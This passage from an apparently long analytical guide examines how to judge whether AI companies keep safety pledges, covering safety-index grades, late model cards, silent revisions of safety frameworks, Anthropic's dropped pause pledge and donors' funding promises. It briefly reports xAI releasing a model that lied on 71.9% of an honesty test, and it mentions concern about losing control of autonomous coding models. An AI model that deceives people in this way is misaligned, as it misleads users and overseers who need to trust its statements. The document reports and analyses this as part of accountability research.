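| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. This edition's new reviewer and two new indicators, on serious safety incidents and military use, may explain part of these changes. Ranks also exaggerate small gaps, such as the hundredth of a point between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. But Meta now scores more than half a grade above xAI, and for the first time since the index began, xAI did not return the institute's survey.

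The index is a worse guide than Wang and colleagues' scores to whether companies keep their promises, because most of it measures other things. DeepSeek gets an F for safety frameworks, but it has never published one, so it has none to break. The F is a fair grade for safety, but it doesn't measure honesty. The institute also counts whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's own survey. A company could decline to do either without breaking a promise.

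On the other hand, a panel can take account of conduct that contradicts a pledge. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any step in the right direction, whatever else the company did. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The reviewers for the index could weigh helpful conduct against conduct that undermined it. They found the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but thought that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that stops someone from criticising the company. This may partly explain why Meta got a respectable 67% from Wang and colleagues but a D+ from the panel.

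The companies' own accounts come mostly from the survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned, though some companies have also replied publicly to particular charges. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny American allegations that they have military ties. The panel criticised Anthropic, the company with the best grade, for "questionable military engagements". When asked about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he didn't know how the system had been used, but that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic had earlier lost a Pentagon contract by refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, so its limits are evidently real. But a company that doesn't know how a customer used its system can't easily tell whether the customer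 stayed within those limits.

Any company with a low grade could object that the reviewers saw only what it had published. The institute largely concedes this, saying that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice and that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

Measuring disclosure separately can reduce this problem. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford launched in October 2023 and repeated in May 2024, uses 100 indicators of how much developers reveal about the resources that go into a model, the model's properties and its use in society. Wang and colleagues modelled their scoring on it. Its trend can help check the other two. If a company's disclosure and conduct scores fall together, the company may have become more secretive rather than more careless, but secrecy is a poor explanation if its conduct score falls while it discloses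 as much as before.

### Google's missing model card

When a company has pledged to disclose safety information, poor disclosure is itself poor conduct. In late March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model, without a model card. A model card is the developer's document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) compares the release with three earlier pledges. In the White House commitments of July 2023, Google promised to publish a report for every major release more powerful than the state of the art, including the safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct later that year and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

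Google replied on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report and model cards were "forthcoming". No card had appeared when Nolan and Kahn published their article a week later.

Google could argue that it had not broken its pledge, because the passages that Nolan and Kahn quote set no deadline and a report some weeks after the launch would still keep the promise. The passages also required Google to publish dangerous-capability results only to the extent that this was responsible, but that would excuse leaving out a result, not a whole report. The best argument against Google is the purpose of the pledge. The report was supposed to include the tests used to decide whether the model was fit for release, and the public can hardly judge that decision if people are already using the model. On 9 April the right entry in Google's record was "late and still open", with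 the publication date to be added when the card came out.

A yes-or-no score cannot include such an entry. Wang and colleagues gave Google 86% for public reporting, based on evidence up to December 2024. Three months later, Google released its best model without a report. The score correctly measured what Google had published about an earlier model, but a company can behave differently when it is in more of a hurry. OpenAI also reported late, publishing the system card (its name for such a report) for its Deep Research tool weeks after release, and critics called Meta's report on Llama 4 short and lacking in detail.

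At Seoul, Google had promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing its models. Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google also left this question unanswered in its statement, although answering no would have kept the promise.

*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, describes a similar dispute in February 2026. In its safety framework, Google says it will evaluate an updated model if the update materially improves performance. Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When asked for new risk evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. It later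 said that it had done further evaluations and that they confirmed the launch was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers from this that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

That inference is plausible but unproven, and Google may well have done the tests it described. But in both episodes, Google said it had done the testing and the public had to take its word for it when the product came out. An assessor should therefore be more confident that Google tests its models than that it will publish the results on time.

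### xAI's honesty threshold

In August 2025, xAI made an unusually exact pledge. Gallagher reports that xAI's safety framework, published six months after the company's own deadline, ruled out deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers that had lied 71.9% of the time on that test.

According to Gallagher, xAI justified the release by saying that the threshold didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. This argument has some merit, since people may care less about whether a programming tool is truthful in conversation than about whether its code runs. Gallagher answers that the threshold was meant to guard against losing control of an AI system, and that this danger is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding models often do.

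The timing is harder to explain than the score. Ayres and Klass list a breach this soon after a promise as one of their warning signs. A developer can hardly build a model in a week, so Grok Code Fast 1 must have been nearly finished when xAI published its threshold. If xAI already intended to exempt coding models, it could have said so in one sentence of the framework. Perhaps the framework's writers didn't know what the model's developers were about to release. In that case the writers may have been sincere, but the company had no working process for applying its policy to launches. The AI Safety Index panel, using its own evidence, similarly found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision.

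A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. xAI might have begun to take its threshold seriously, it might have worked on the model until it just passed, or it might have been lucky. We can't tell which from a single result so close to the threshold. Results from the next few models would help, provided that xAI doesn't change the threshold.

(Gallagher is the source for both the charge and xAI's reply. Anyone who has to rely on this episode should read the August 2025 framework and the model's own documentation first.)

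### Lists of broken promises

Watchdogs and campaigners are often the first to notice broken promises, and some publish lists of them. ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees*, for example, compares what AI companies and their leaders say with what they do. One entry pairs the claim that Anthropic "will not work to advance state-of-the-art capabilities" with its launch of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic advertised as raising the industry bar. The charge is serious, and it is worth checking who made the promise, how they worded it, and whether it had conditions. The list doesn't include Anthropic's response.

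Most of the other entries about Anthropic and OpenAI don't concern promises. Amodei's warning that AI could cause large-scale destruction within a few years was a forecast and didn't commit him to any action. Lobbying against a Californian safety bill may be inconsistent with that warning, but it doesn't break a promise. Sam Altman once said that AI going badly could mean "lights out for all of us" and later described his worst fear as harm to the industry. He may have changed his mind or been addressing a different audience, but he hadn't committed himself to any action either.

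The larger problem is that such a list contains only failures, so nobody can work out from it how often a company keeps its word. The list also depends on where its compilers looked. In Wang and colleagues' tables, OpenAI and Anthropic together have 11 zeros out of a possible 60, while Apple alone has 26 out of 30. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic get the scrutiny because they are famous and have promised a great deal. Someone who judged companies by counting the entries against them would trust the ones that promise least or that nobody watches.

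Gallagher's article has the same bias. It describes failures at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but no pledges that they kept. Its charges also differ in strength. One is that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without safeguards that its framework required for a model so good at hacking. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were meant only for models that can also act on their own over long periods. The outside commentators Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz didn't find the wording ambiguous. OpenAI seems to have the weaker case, but its record should list this as a dispute over wording, which is a different sort of failure from exceeding a numerical limit.

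Companies have the opposite bias when they report on themselves. At least eight of the signatories have published accounts of how they met the White House commitments, and Wang and colleagues disagreed with some of these accounts. Meta, for instance, claimed to have shared information about risks by publishing material that anyone could read, but the commitment was to share it with other companies and governments. Anthropic's account is more useful than most because it lists every commitment the company has made and what it did about each one. This shows readers where to look for gaps, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic kept its commitments.

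An assessor can avoid both biases by listing the pledges before looking at the outcomes. The assessor could take every document that a company signed or published as a commitment between two dates, write out each promise in it, and then put about the same effort into finding out what became of each. A campaigner's list is still a useful source of leads. If it points to a promise in a blog post that the assessor had missed, the assessor should add all the other promises in that post too, including the routine ones that the company kept, because adding only the campaigner's example would bring the bias back.

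Suppose that this produces 20 pledges. Two aren't due yet. Of the other 18, the company kept nine and broke four, and for five nobody outside can tell, as with OpenAI's 20% of computing power on some readings. A campaigner would list four promises, all broken, and the company's own website would list nine, all kept. The honest answer is that the company kept somewhere between nine and 14 of the 18, or 50% to 78%. (A pledge that the company rewrote before it fell due needs a category of its own, or the company could improve its record by editing.)

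These 18 pledges won't all matter equally. A company that publishes its intended-use statements on time but releases a model it had promised to hold back has kept one promise and broken a more important one. It is better to mark the few most important pledges before looking up the outcomes, and to report them separately. If any of them are among the five with unknown outcomes, they are the ones to ask the company about first.

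## Compare versions to see whether the pledge was changed

In June 2026 xAI dropped the 50% threshold for lying on the MASK test from its safety framework. The new text refers to acceptance criteria with "a margin of security" but gives no number, and xAI published no account of the change. Zhu found the change by comparing the two versions (*Silent Revision*, 2026). xAI's next model could lie on every question in the test without exceeding any numerical limit in the framework.

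A company that can edit its own pledge can avoid ever formally breaking it. Suppose a developer promises to stop training if a test shows that a model is dangerous, then deletes the promise the day before the test. The developer has never violated its policy, because the promise was gone before the test could trigger it, and someone who reads only the current version will find nothing wrong.

Changing a pledge isn't misconduct in itself. For example, the changelog at the back of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) records that in 2024 the company lengthened one interval between full assessments of its models from three months to six. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had led its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. Outsiders could see what had changed and judge the reason for themselves.

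### Tracing a commitment to its successor

The first step is to collect every version. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, did this for the twelve developers that published frameworks after the 2024 Seoul summit, and collected 43 framework files and nine companion documents. Fourteen of the files came from the Internet Archive. In nine cases a developer had replaced a file without updating its version label, and two of those replacements materially changed a commitment. Anyone who intends to rely on a pledge should therefore save a copy the day they read it.

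The next step is to list the commitments in the older version and look for each one's successor, meaning the passage in the newer version that deals with the same subject, even if the developer has moved or reworded it. The assessor then marks each commitment as:

- kept, if nothing of substance changed
- strengthened
- weakened
- removed
- moved, if it survives only in another document or among non-binding recommendations

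Commitments that appear only in the newer version go on a separate list of additions.

Zhu treats a change as substantive if it alters any of six things: the scope of the commitment, the threshold or trigger, who has to act, how strongly the wording binds, how much the developer discloses, or what follows from a bad result. A developer can therefore weaken a promise without changing the word "will", for example by promising to test fewer models. Some commitments become stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Zhu counts these as weakened, but someone assessing a single company can record both changes.

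Finally, the assessor reads the developer's account of the revision, which may be a changelog, a blog post or a redline (a copy of the document with every edit marked). The assessor asks whether someone who had read only that account would know that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Four of Zhu's cases show the range of answers.

| Developer | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | The developer's account |
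|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Not to release a model that tests as high-risk | To deploy it if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate | States the change outright |
| Microsoft | To discuss improvements to the framework every six months | To do so at least every twelve months | Mentions "adjusting" the schedule, but not in which direction |
| OpenAI | To keep enabling outside research and government access | To use third-party evaluation at its own discretion | Doesn't mention it in a twelve-item changelog |
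| xAI | To keep lying on MASK below one answer in two | To apply criteria without a number | None exists |

Meta's change is probably the most serious of the four and also the easiest to discover. The record needs to show separately whether a developer was open about a change and whether the change was a good one.

### The silent revision rate

A silent revision is a material change to a published commitment that the developer's own account of the revision does not identify. Zhu's measure is the share of material changes that are silent. It comes in two forms because accounts like Microsoft's identify a change only in part:

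Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Zhu found 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not identify 27. The strict rate includes the partly announced changes and is (27 + 31) ÷ 86, or 67%. The lenient rate leaves them out and is 27 ÷ 86, or 31%.

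Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers. For eight of the pairs, which contain 392 material changes, the developers published some account of the revision. The strict rate for these changes is 64% and the lenient rate is 30%. The other four pairs are all xAI's and contain 88 material changes. Zhu leaves these out of both rates because xAI published no account to check them against. This is defensible, but it leaves the developer that explained least without a score. Counting all of xAI's changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

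The strict rate is more robust than the lenient one. In an earlier round of coding, the strict rate was 67% and the lenient rate 53%. Zhu then re-examined the disputed cases and moved many of them from silent to partly announced, which lowered the lenient rate to 30% but hardly changed the strict one. The lenient rate therefore depends heavily on how vague a remark can be and still count as a mention. Both rates also depend on how finely the assessor divides the text. If all the changes within one section count as a single unit, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

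The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only human coder. A Claude model did the first round of coding with Zhu's codebook, Zhu decided the disputed cases, and Claude models also did the checking. The hardest judgement was whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent. On a sample of these cases, two of the checking models' agreement with Zhu was only 0.59 and 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Even tentative conclusions usually require at least 0.667. Models from one family may also make the same mistakes.

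Another problem is that Anthropic makes Claude and also accounts for 165 of the 392 changes. The results favor Anthropic only slightly, with a strict rate of 62% for its two revisions and 66% for the other developers' six combined. But the coding could easily produce a difference that small in either direction. Zhu has released the materials a human coder would need to repeat the exercise, and until someone does, no figure more precise than "roughly two-thirds" is justified.

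### Which way the changes go

Zhu could trace 306 material changes to an older commitment, and 230 of them (75%) weakened, removed or moved that commitment. The share stays between 67% and 78% when any one developer is left out.

The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of them from a single revision by Meta. Counting every addition as a strengthening lowers the share of changes that weaken a framework to about 48%. The 75% figure is more relevant to someone who made plans around an existing promise, because a new promise about something else doesn't make up for weakening that one. Neither percentage is enough to judge whether the frameworks as a whole are getting weaker, because both give a promise to publish a report the same weight as a promise not to release a dangerous model.

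Developers were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening it. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers were therefore about equally likely to leave out either kind of change altogether, but when they weakened a commitment, they more often mentioned the subject without saying which way it had changed. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 54 strengthenings, but it was in the same direction in seven of the eight pairs.

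Zhu doesn't conclude that anyone meant to hide anything. The people who write changelogs may just be proud of the new parts. The study also doesn't compare these results with other industries, so we can't tell from it whether two-thirds is unusually high.

A longer explanation doesn't seem to solve the problem. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to over 14,000 words and still has a strict rate of 67%. A redline works better. Five weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) made five material changes, and the company published a redline that marked all of them. Without it, a reader of the changelog and version history would have missed one change and learned only the subject of another. Even a redline doesn't show which edits matter, so Zhu proposes that developers list each material change and its direction. An outsider can ask any company for such a list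 and note any refusal.

### A score belongs to one version

Comparing versions shows how a framework has changed but not how good it was to begin with. A company could go years without weakening a policy that never committed it to anything.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline by scoring the same twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, and many of the low marks are for vagueness. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about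 major decisions like pausing development.

Stelling and colleagues also compared versions for two developers that revised their frameworks during the study, and found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. Zhu checked cases from this comparison against the original documents and used them to calibrate the later study. One case concerns the point at which Google DeepMind treats a model as dangerously good at AI research. Version 2.0 of its framework referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates", although Google announced that it had "sharpened" such definitions. The new wording removes the figure, so outsiders can no longer argue about whether progress has reached it. In the same revision, Google replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". It also changed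 its commitment on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, from "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary".

xAI's August 2025 revision replaced a commitment to have external red teams test its safeguards, and the company again did not explain why. Google's record is more mixed than these examples suggest, because its next revision strengthened ten commitments and weakened six.

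A score or grade should always be labelled with the version it refers to. For instance, Anthropic's 34% applies to a policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In it, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards did not keep up with its models. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter levels for more dangerous models. ASL-3, for example, is meant to stop terrorists and criminals, but not the best-equipped states, from misusing or stealing a model.

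Zhu and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, quote the relevant parts of the first version. The middle row comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

| Version | If the required safeguards aren't ready | What would release Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause scaling, delay deployment, or both | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
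| 2.2, May 2025 | Use interim measures. If those fail, withdraw the model or delete its weights. Pause training of equally capable models until ASL-3 security is in place | A rival passing a danger threshold, or being about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Keep ASL-3 protections in any case. Delay a highly capable model only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures | Losing its lead, or competitors lacking such measures |

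Successive versions show a gradual retreat. The general promise to pause had already narrowed by the second version, a change Zhu calls a silent weakening. In fact, Anthropic described the 2024 update as "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The text still included a pause as late as version 2.2, but by then it applied to training and depended only on security.

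According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's old policy began with strict safeguards, which the company could relax if rivals did not match them. Under version 3.0, Anthropic begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. It lists the stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry and writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In exchange, it promises a public Risk Report on its models every three to six months and a published list of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". It did not lower any protections already in place.

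Anthropic announced only some of these changes. Zhu counts the end of the unilateral pause as announced, which is fair, because the company explained at length why it was loosening what it would do alone. However, the announcement never uses the word "pause", and the argument against one developer pausing while others carry on appears only in the policy itself. Anthropic didn't mention other changes at all. It had promised to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, but the list, which had one entry in version 2.2 (cyberattacks), is missing from version 3.0. The company also dropped its commitments on security audits from the policy and didn't tell readers that a weaker version survives in a separate compliance document.

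These omissions matter because Anthropic had promised in version 2.2 to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log". The two-sentence changelog entry for version 3.0 describes the update as a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement. If Zhu's count is even roughly right, Anthropic didn't keep this promise, unless linking to a general explanation counts as recording the differences. The breach is small, but it is much easier to establish than anything about the pause, because the promise applied on a known date and anyone can read the changelog.

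### The defence and the reply

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It says that if one careful company pauses while the others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the careful one will no longer be able to do safety research on the strongest models.

Anthropic (2026) adds that its thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that they are safe. But a long laboratory trial left it unclear whether they are dangerous, so the company has only a weak case for asking others to stop. It also cites the research organisation RAND, which considers the strictest standard of protection for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic says that it could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy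 to meet, but that this would have gone against the purpose of the policy, so it chose to change the text openly before reaching those levels.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thinks it was a mistake to make such specific commitments earlier. One reason, which Williams and Freund report, is that if crossing a threshold means an enormous bill or a complete halt, a company has a strong incentive to decide that it hasn't crossed it.

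Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, accepts much of this in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it wasn't going to keep its promises, which he considers more honest than quietly breaking them later. But he maintains that Anthropic did break promises people had relied on, and that this makes it harder to trust the company in future and harder for companies and governments to trust each other. He also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic should never have published it, and that the company was right to drop it but should still be held accountable.

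The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Anthropic and Karnofsky argue that pausing alone would be a bad decision. Mowshowitz objects that people made choices relying on the promise, and doesn't claim that the company should pause merely because it once said it would. Showing that the new policy is wiser doesn't make up for the broken promise to an engineer who took a job at Anthropic because it would stop if necessary.

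Anthropic still says it *will* publish the Risk Reports and *will* keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and outsiders can check whether the reports come out on time. So Mowshowitz goes too far when he writes that from now on there are "no commitments, only statements of intent".

One weakness of the collective-action argument is that companies could all lower their standards while each truthfully said it was only responding to the others. OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections, and Google's lets it consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already created. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, came to view Anthropic's update fairly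 favourably, but they argue that if only collective action can work, the company should be pushing harder for regulation than it seems to be.

Whether dropping the pause was a breach or an amendment depends on two passages in version 2.2. The escape clause applied only if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and lobby the American government for action. It did not use this clause, and writes in version 3.0 that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while reckless ones move ahead, "has not yet arisen". It instead used the ordinary procedure for changes, which sets no limit on what may be changed. Under that procedure, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose a change, and the board approves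 it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Formally, then, Anthropic did not break its promise to pause. But a promise that the board can withdraw at any time commits the company to very little, and the old text suggested a stronger commitment. It included a narrow exception for extreme emergencies, which a company would not need if it could abandon the pledge whenever it liked, so readers had good reason to think that Anthropic had no other way out. Williams and Freund also find that many people took the pause to be binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

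### Did Anthropic mean it in 2023?

In 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but it may still have been sincere in 2023, and some of the evidence suggests that it was. Ayres and Klass treat a lack of preparation as a warning sign, and Anthropic did prepare. It developed filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards without being certain that its models had crossed the threshold. However, Anthropic says that it did this at reasonable cost. Its preparations therefore show that it was willing to pay for safeguards, but they are weaker evidence that it would have stopped work.

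The most troubling evidence comes from Anthropic itself, which wrote in its 2026 announcement that it had recognised that some of the later safeguards would probably be "difficult or impossible" for it to achieve alone, and had hoped that governments would be helping by then. If so, a pause was a real possibility, because the policy required one if that help didn't come. The difficulty of the safeguards is no excuse, because a company can always pause, and Anthropic had promised to do so if it couldn't put them in place.

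Whether the pledge was sincere depends on what Anthropic's leaders in 2023 intended to do if no help came. They may have meant to stop, then changed their minds after watching their rivals and the politics. They may never have decided, in which case the promise they published was firmer than their intentions. Or they may have expected all along to rewrite the policy, which would have been insincere. Karnofsky's views don't help here, because he wasn't at Anthropic when it made the commitments. Most plausibly, the leaders meant to build the safeguards and had not firmly decided what to do if they couldn't, but this is a guess.

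Better evidence may exist. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to write internal procedures for pausing training, to run exercises on them, and to warn people inside the company that pauses might happen. If it can show that it held the exercises and that someone worked out what a pause would cost, it was still taking the possibility seriously in 2025. If it never held them, that would count against it on two promises.

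The episode is more informative about Anthropic's reliability. Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause, then dropped it after 29 months, before anything had triggered it. Over the same period, it did put in place the safeguards it could manage. An assessor should therefore expect Anthropic to keep promises whose burden it can manage and to rewrite those that might jeopardize its place among the leading developers, usually with an explanation.

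On that basis, readers can be fairly confident that Anthropic will publish at least the next few Risk Reports. Its promise to delay a highly capable model while it is clearly ahead is much less reliable, because the promise ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead, and nobody outside can check that belief. The wording may also change again. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, the fourth revision in under five months. Anthropic has published redlines for these later revisions, so readers can at least check whether the delay clause is still there.

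## Follow the money that donors and foundations promised

A donor can weaken a pledge of money without changing its wording, by counting the money as given before anyone has received it. Old copies of the pledge won't reveal this, though they can expose a developer's edits to its safety framework. An assessor therefore has to find out what stage each sum has reached between promise and receipt.

### From the announcement to the laboratory

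Suppose a founder announces $100 million for AI safety. She moves $60 million of shares into a fund, the fund grants $20 million to an organisation that hands out research money, and that organisation pays $5 million to a laboratory. Each step gets its own press release. The announced amounts add up to $185 million, but they are all parts of the same $100 million, and only $5 million has reached the laboratory.

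| Stage | What has happened | Where to look | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | The donor has stated an intention | The donor's own words | Whether the money exists, and who could claim it |
| Legally committed | The donor has signed something a recipient could enforce | Grant agreements, court exhibits | Almost everything, unless somebody sues |
| Transferred | A foundation or donor-advised fund owns the money | Foundation tax returns, securities filings | When, if ever, the money moves on |
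| Granted | The fund has chosen a recipient and a sum | Grant databases, tax returns | Instalments and conditions |
| Paid out | The people doing the work have the money | The recipient's accounts | Whether they would have had it anyway |

Donated money can sit unspent for years in a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity. The donor permanently gives up ownership and takes the tax deduction immediately, but she can recommend grants whenever she likes because American law sets no deadline for emptying the account. The charity reports these accounts as one total, so outsiders can't trace a single donor's money.

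Private foundations are easier to follow. They have to list their grants on a public tax return, Form 990-PF, and spend about 5% of their investments each year. Office costs count towards the 5%, and a transfer to a donor-advised fund can too. Directors and top executives of listed American companies have to report gifts of their own shares within two business days, but they don't have to name the recipient.

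Tax returns come out late. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reports that the New York Times obtained the OpenAI Foundation's 2025 return only around the start of December 2026. Unless the foundation announced it, a grant from January 2025 could have gone unseen for 23 months. A return can also include money that hasn't been paid yet. Charities that use ordinary accrual accounting record an unconditional promise in the year they make it, so a three-year grant may appear in full while two-thirds of it is still unpaid. Asking the recipient is usually the quickest way to check whether a grant has been paid.

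The double counting in the founder's case can also happen with real gifts. In February 2026 OpenAI promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, which the British government's AI Security Institute created to fund independent research. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* puts the fund's total at more than £27 million, including OpenAI's contribution, so adding the two figures would count the gift twice. Researchers get nothing until the fund picks their projects, typically for £50,000 to £1 million each. The pledge is still good by the field's standards, because it has a fixed sum, a named recipient and a selection process that OpenAI says it won't influence.

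### When the pledge is in shares

Most of the large fortunes behind AI safety pledges consist of shares in AI companies, so their value changes with investors' views of the industry. When OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, its chairman, Bret Taylor (2025), valued the foundation's stake at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone*. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* mistakenly gives that figure as the value of the whole business. Investors valued all of OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and $1.25 trillion in November, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. If the foundation had kept a 26% stake throughout, its value would have grown from $222 billion to $325 billion. The real figures are probably lower, because each sale of new shares reduces the percentage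 held by existing owners.

A pledge of a fixed sum becomes easier to keep as the donor's shares rise in value. The foundation's promise of $25 billion was 19% of its stake at the October 2025 valuation and would be less than 8% of a stake worth $325 billion. A percentage pledge commits the donor to the same share of the holding whatever its value, but recipients can't tell how much money they will get. Arab48's *تمويل جديد لـ"أوبن إيه آي" بقيمة 11 مليار دولار* (2026) reports that some investors cut their estimate of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion before its listing. That lowered the potential value of the founders' pledge by a quarter without any change in the founders' intentions.

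A foundation also can't spend the value of its shares until someone buys them, and investors who pay a high price for 1% of a company may not pay it for 20%. According to Slashdot's description of its tax return, the OpenAI Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. It became the largest charity in the United States by assets, but it didn't have much more to spend.

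### The billion dollars behind OpenAI's launch

In December 2015 OpenAI introduced itself as a nonprofit research laboratory whose funders had committed $1 billion. It named Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Peter Thiel and other backers but did not say how much any of them had committed. It said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years. OpenAI has since said that the nonprofit received about $130 million in donations, or 13% of the amount committed.

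The announcement didn't say how much each donor would give, so no particular donor owed the missing $870 million, though Musk came closest. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that the nonprofit described him as committed to eventually donating as much as $1 billion. In a 2015 email that OpenAI published in 2024, Musk urged the others to announce far more than $100 million so that they wouldn't look hopeless next to Google and Facebook, and he offered to cover whatever the other donors didn't provide.

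When Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose, OpenAI's lawyers questioned him under oath about his own giving. He agreed that he had spoken of up to a billion dollars and said he had contributed $38 million "in monetary terms", according to AIChief's *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars*. Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026) gives the same figure, from OpenAI, for his donations before he left the board in 2018. PBS News' *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (2026) also gives $38 million and dates the first donation to December 2015. Musk's original complaint claimed more than $44 million. He paid rent on an office building until 2020, which may explain the difference, but that is a guess.

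Either figure is far below the $100 million that Musk said in a 2023 post he had donated. If the sworn figure is right, he had given less than half of that. This discrepancy matters more for judging his word than the missing $962 million does, because "up to" and "eventually" left him free to give less, whereas the post was a claim about money already paid.

Musk's explanation is that he lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders. He also says that he contributed his reputation and the company's name, and that without him it would not exist. In The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*, he describes the money as "essentially free funding" for what became an $800 billion company. A donor who believes that a charity has betrayed its purpose has a good reason to stop paying. (The court rejected his suit, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over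 Elon Musk* reports.)

The dates only partly support Musk's explanation. AIChief reports that he made his last quarterly payment of $5 million in May 2017, but OpenAI didn't create its profit-making subsidiary until 2019. The subsidiary therefore can't have been the reason he stopped those payments, though earlier arguments about the company's direction could have been. He also kept paying the rent for three years, so he didn't withdraw all his support at once.

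In 2015, OpenAI's funders probably intended something closer to "a billion if needed" than an unconditional billion. Musk's email shows that he chose the figure partly for how it would sound. But he also offered to cover any shortfall, which suggests he was prepared to pay a great deal, and OpenAI had said openly that it would need little of the money soon. A laboratory hiring on the strength of that announcement should have asked how much each donor had committed in writing.

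### The FTX Future Fund

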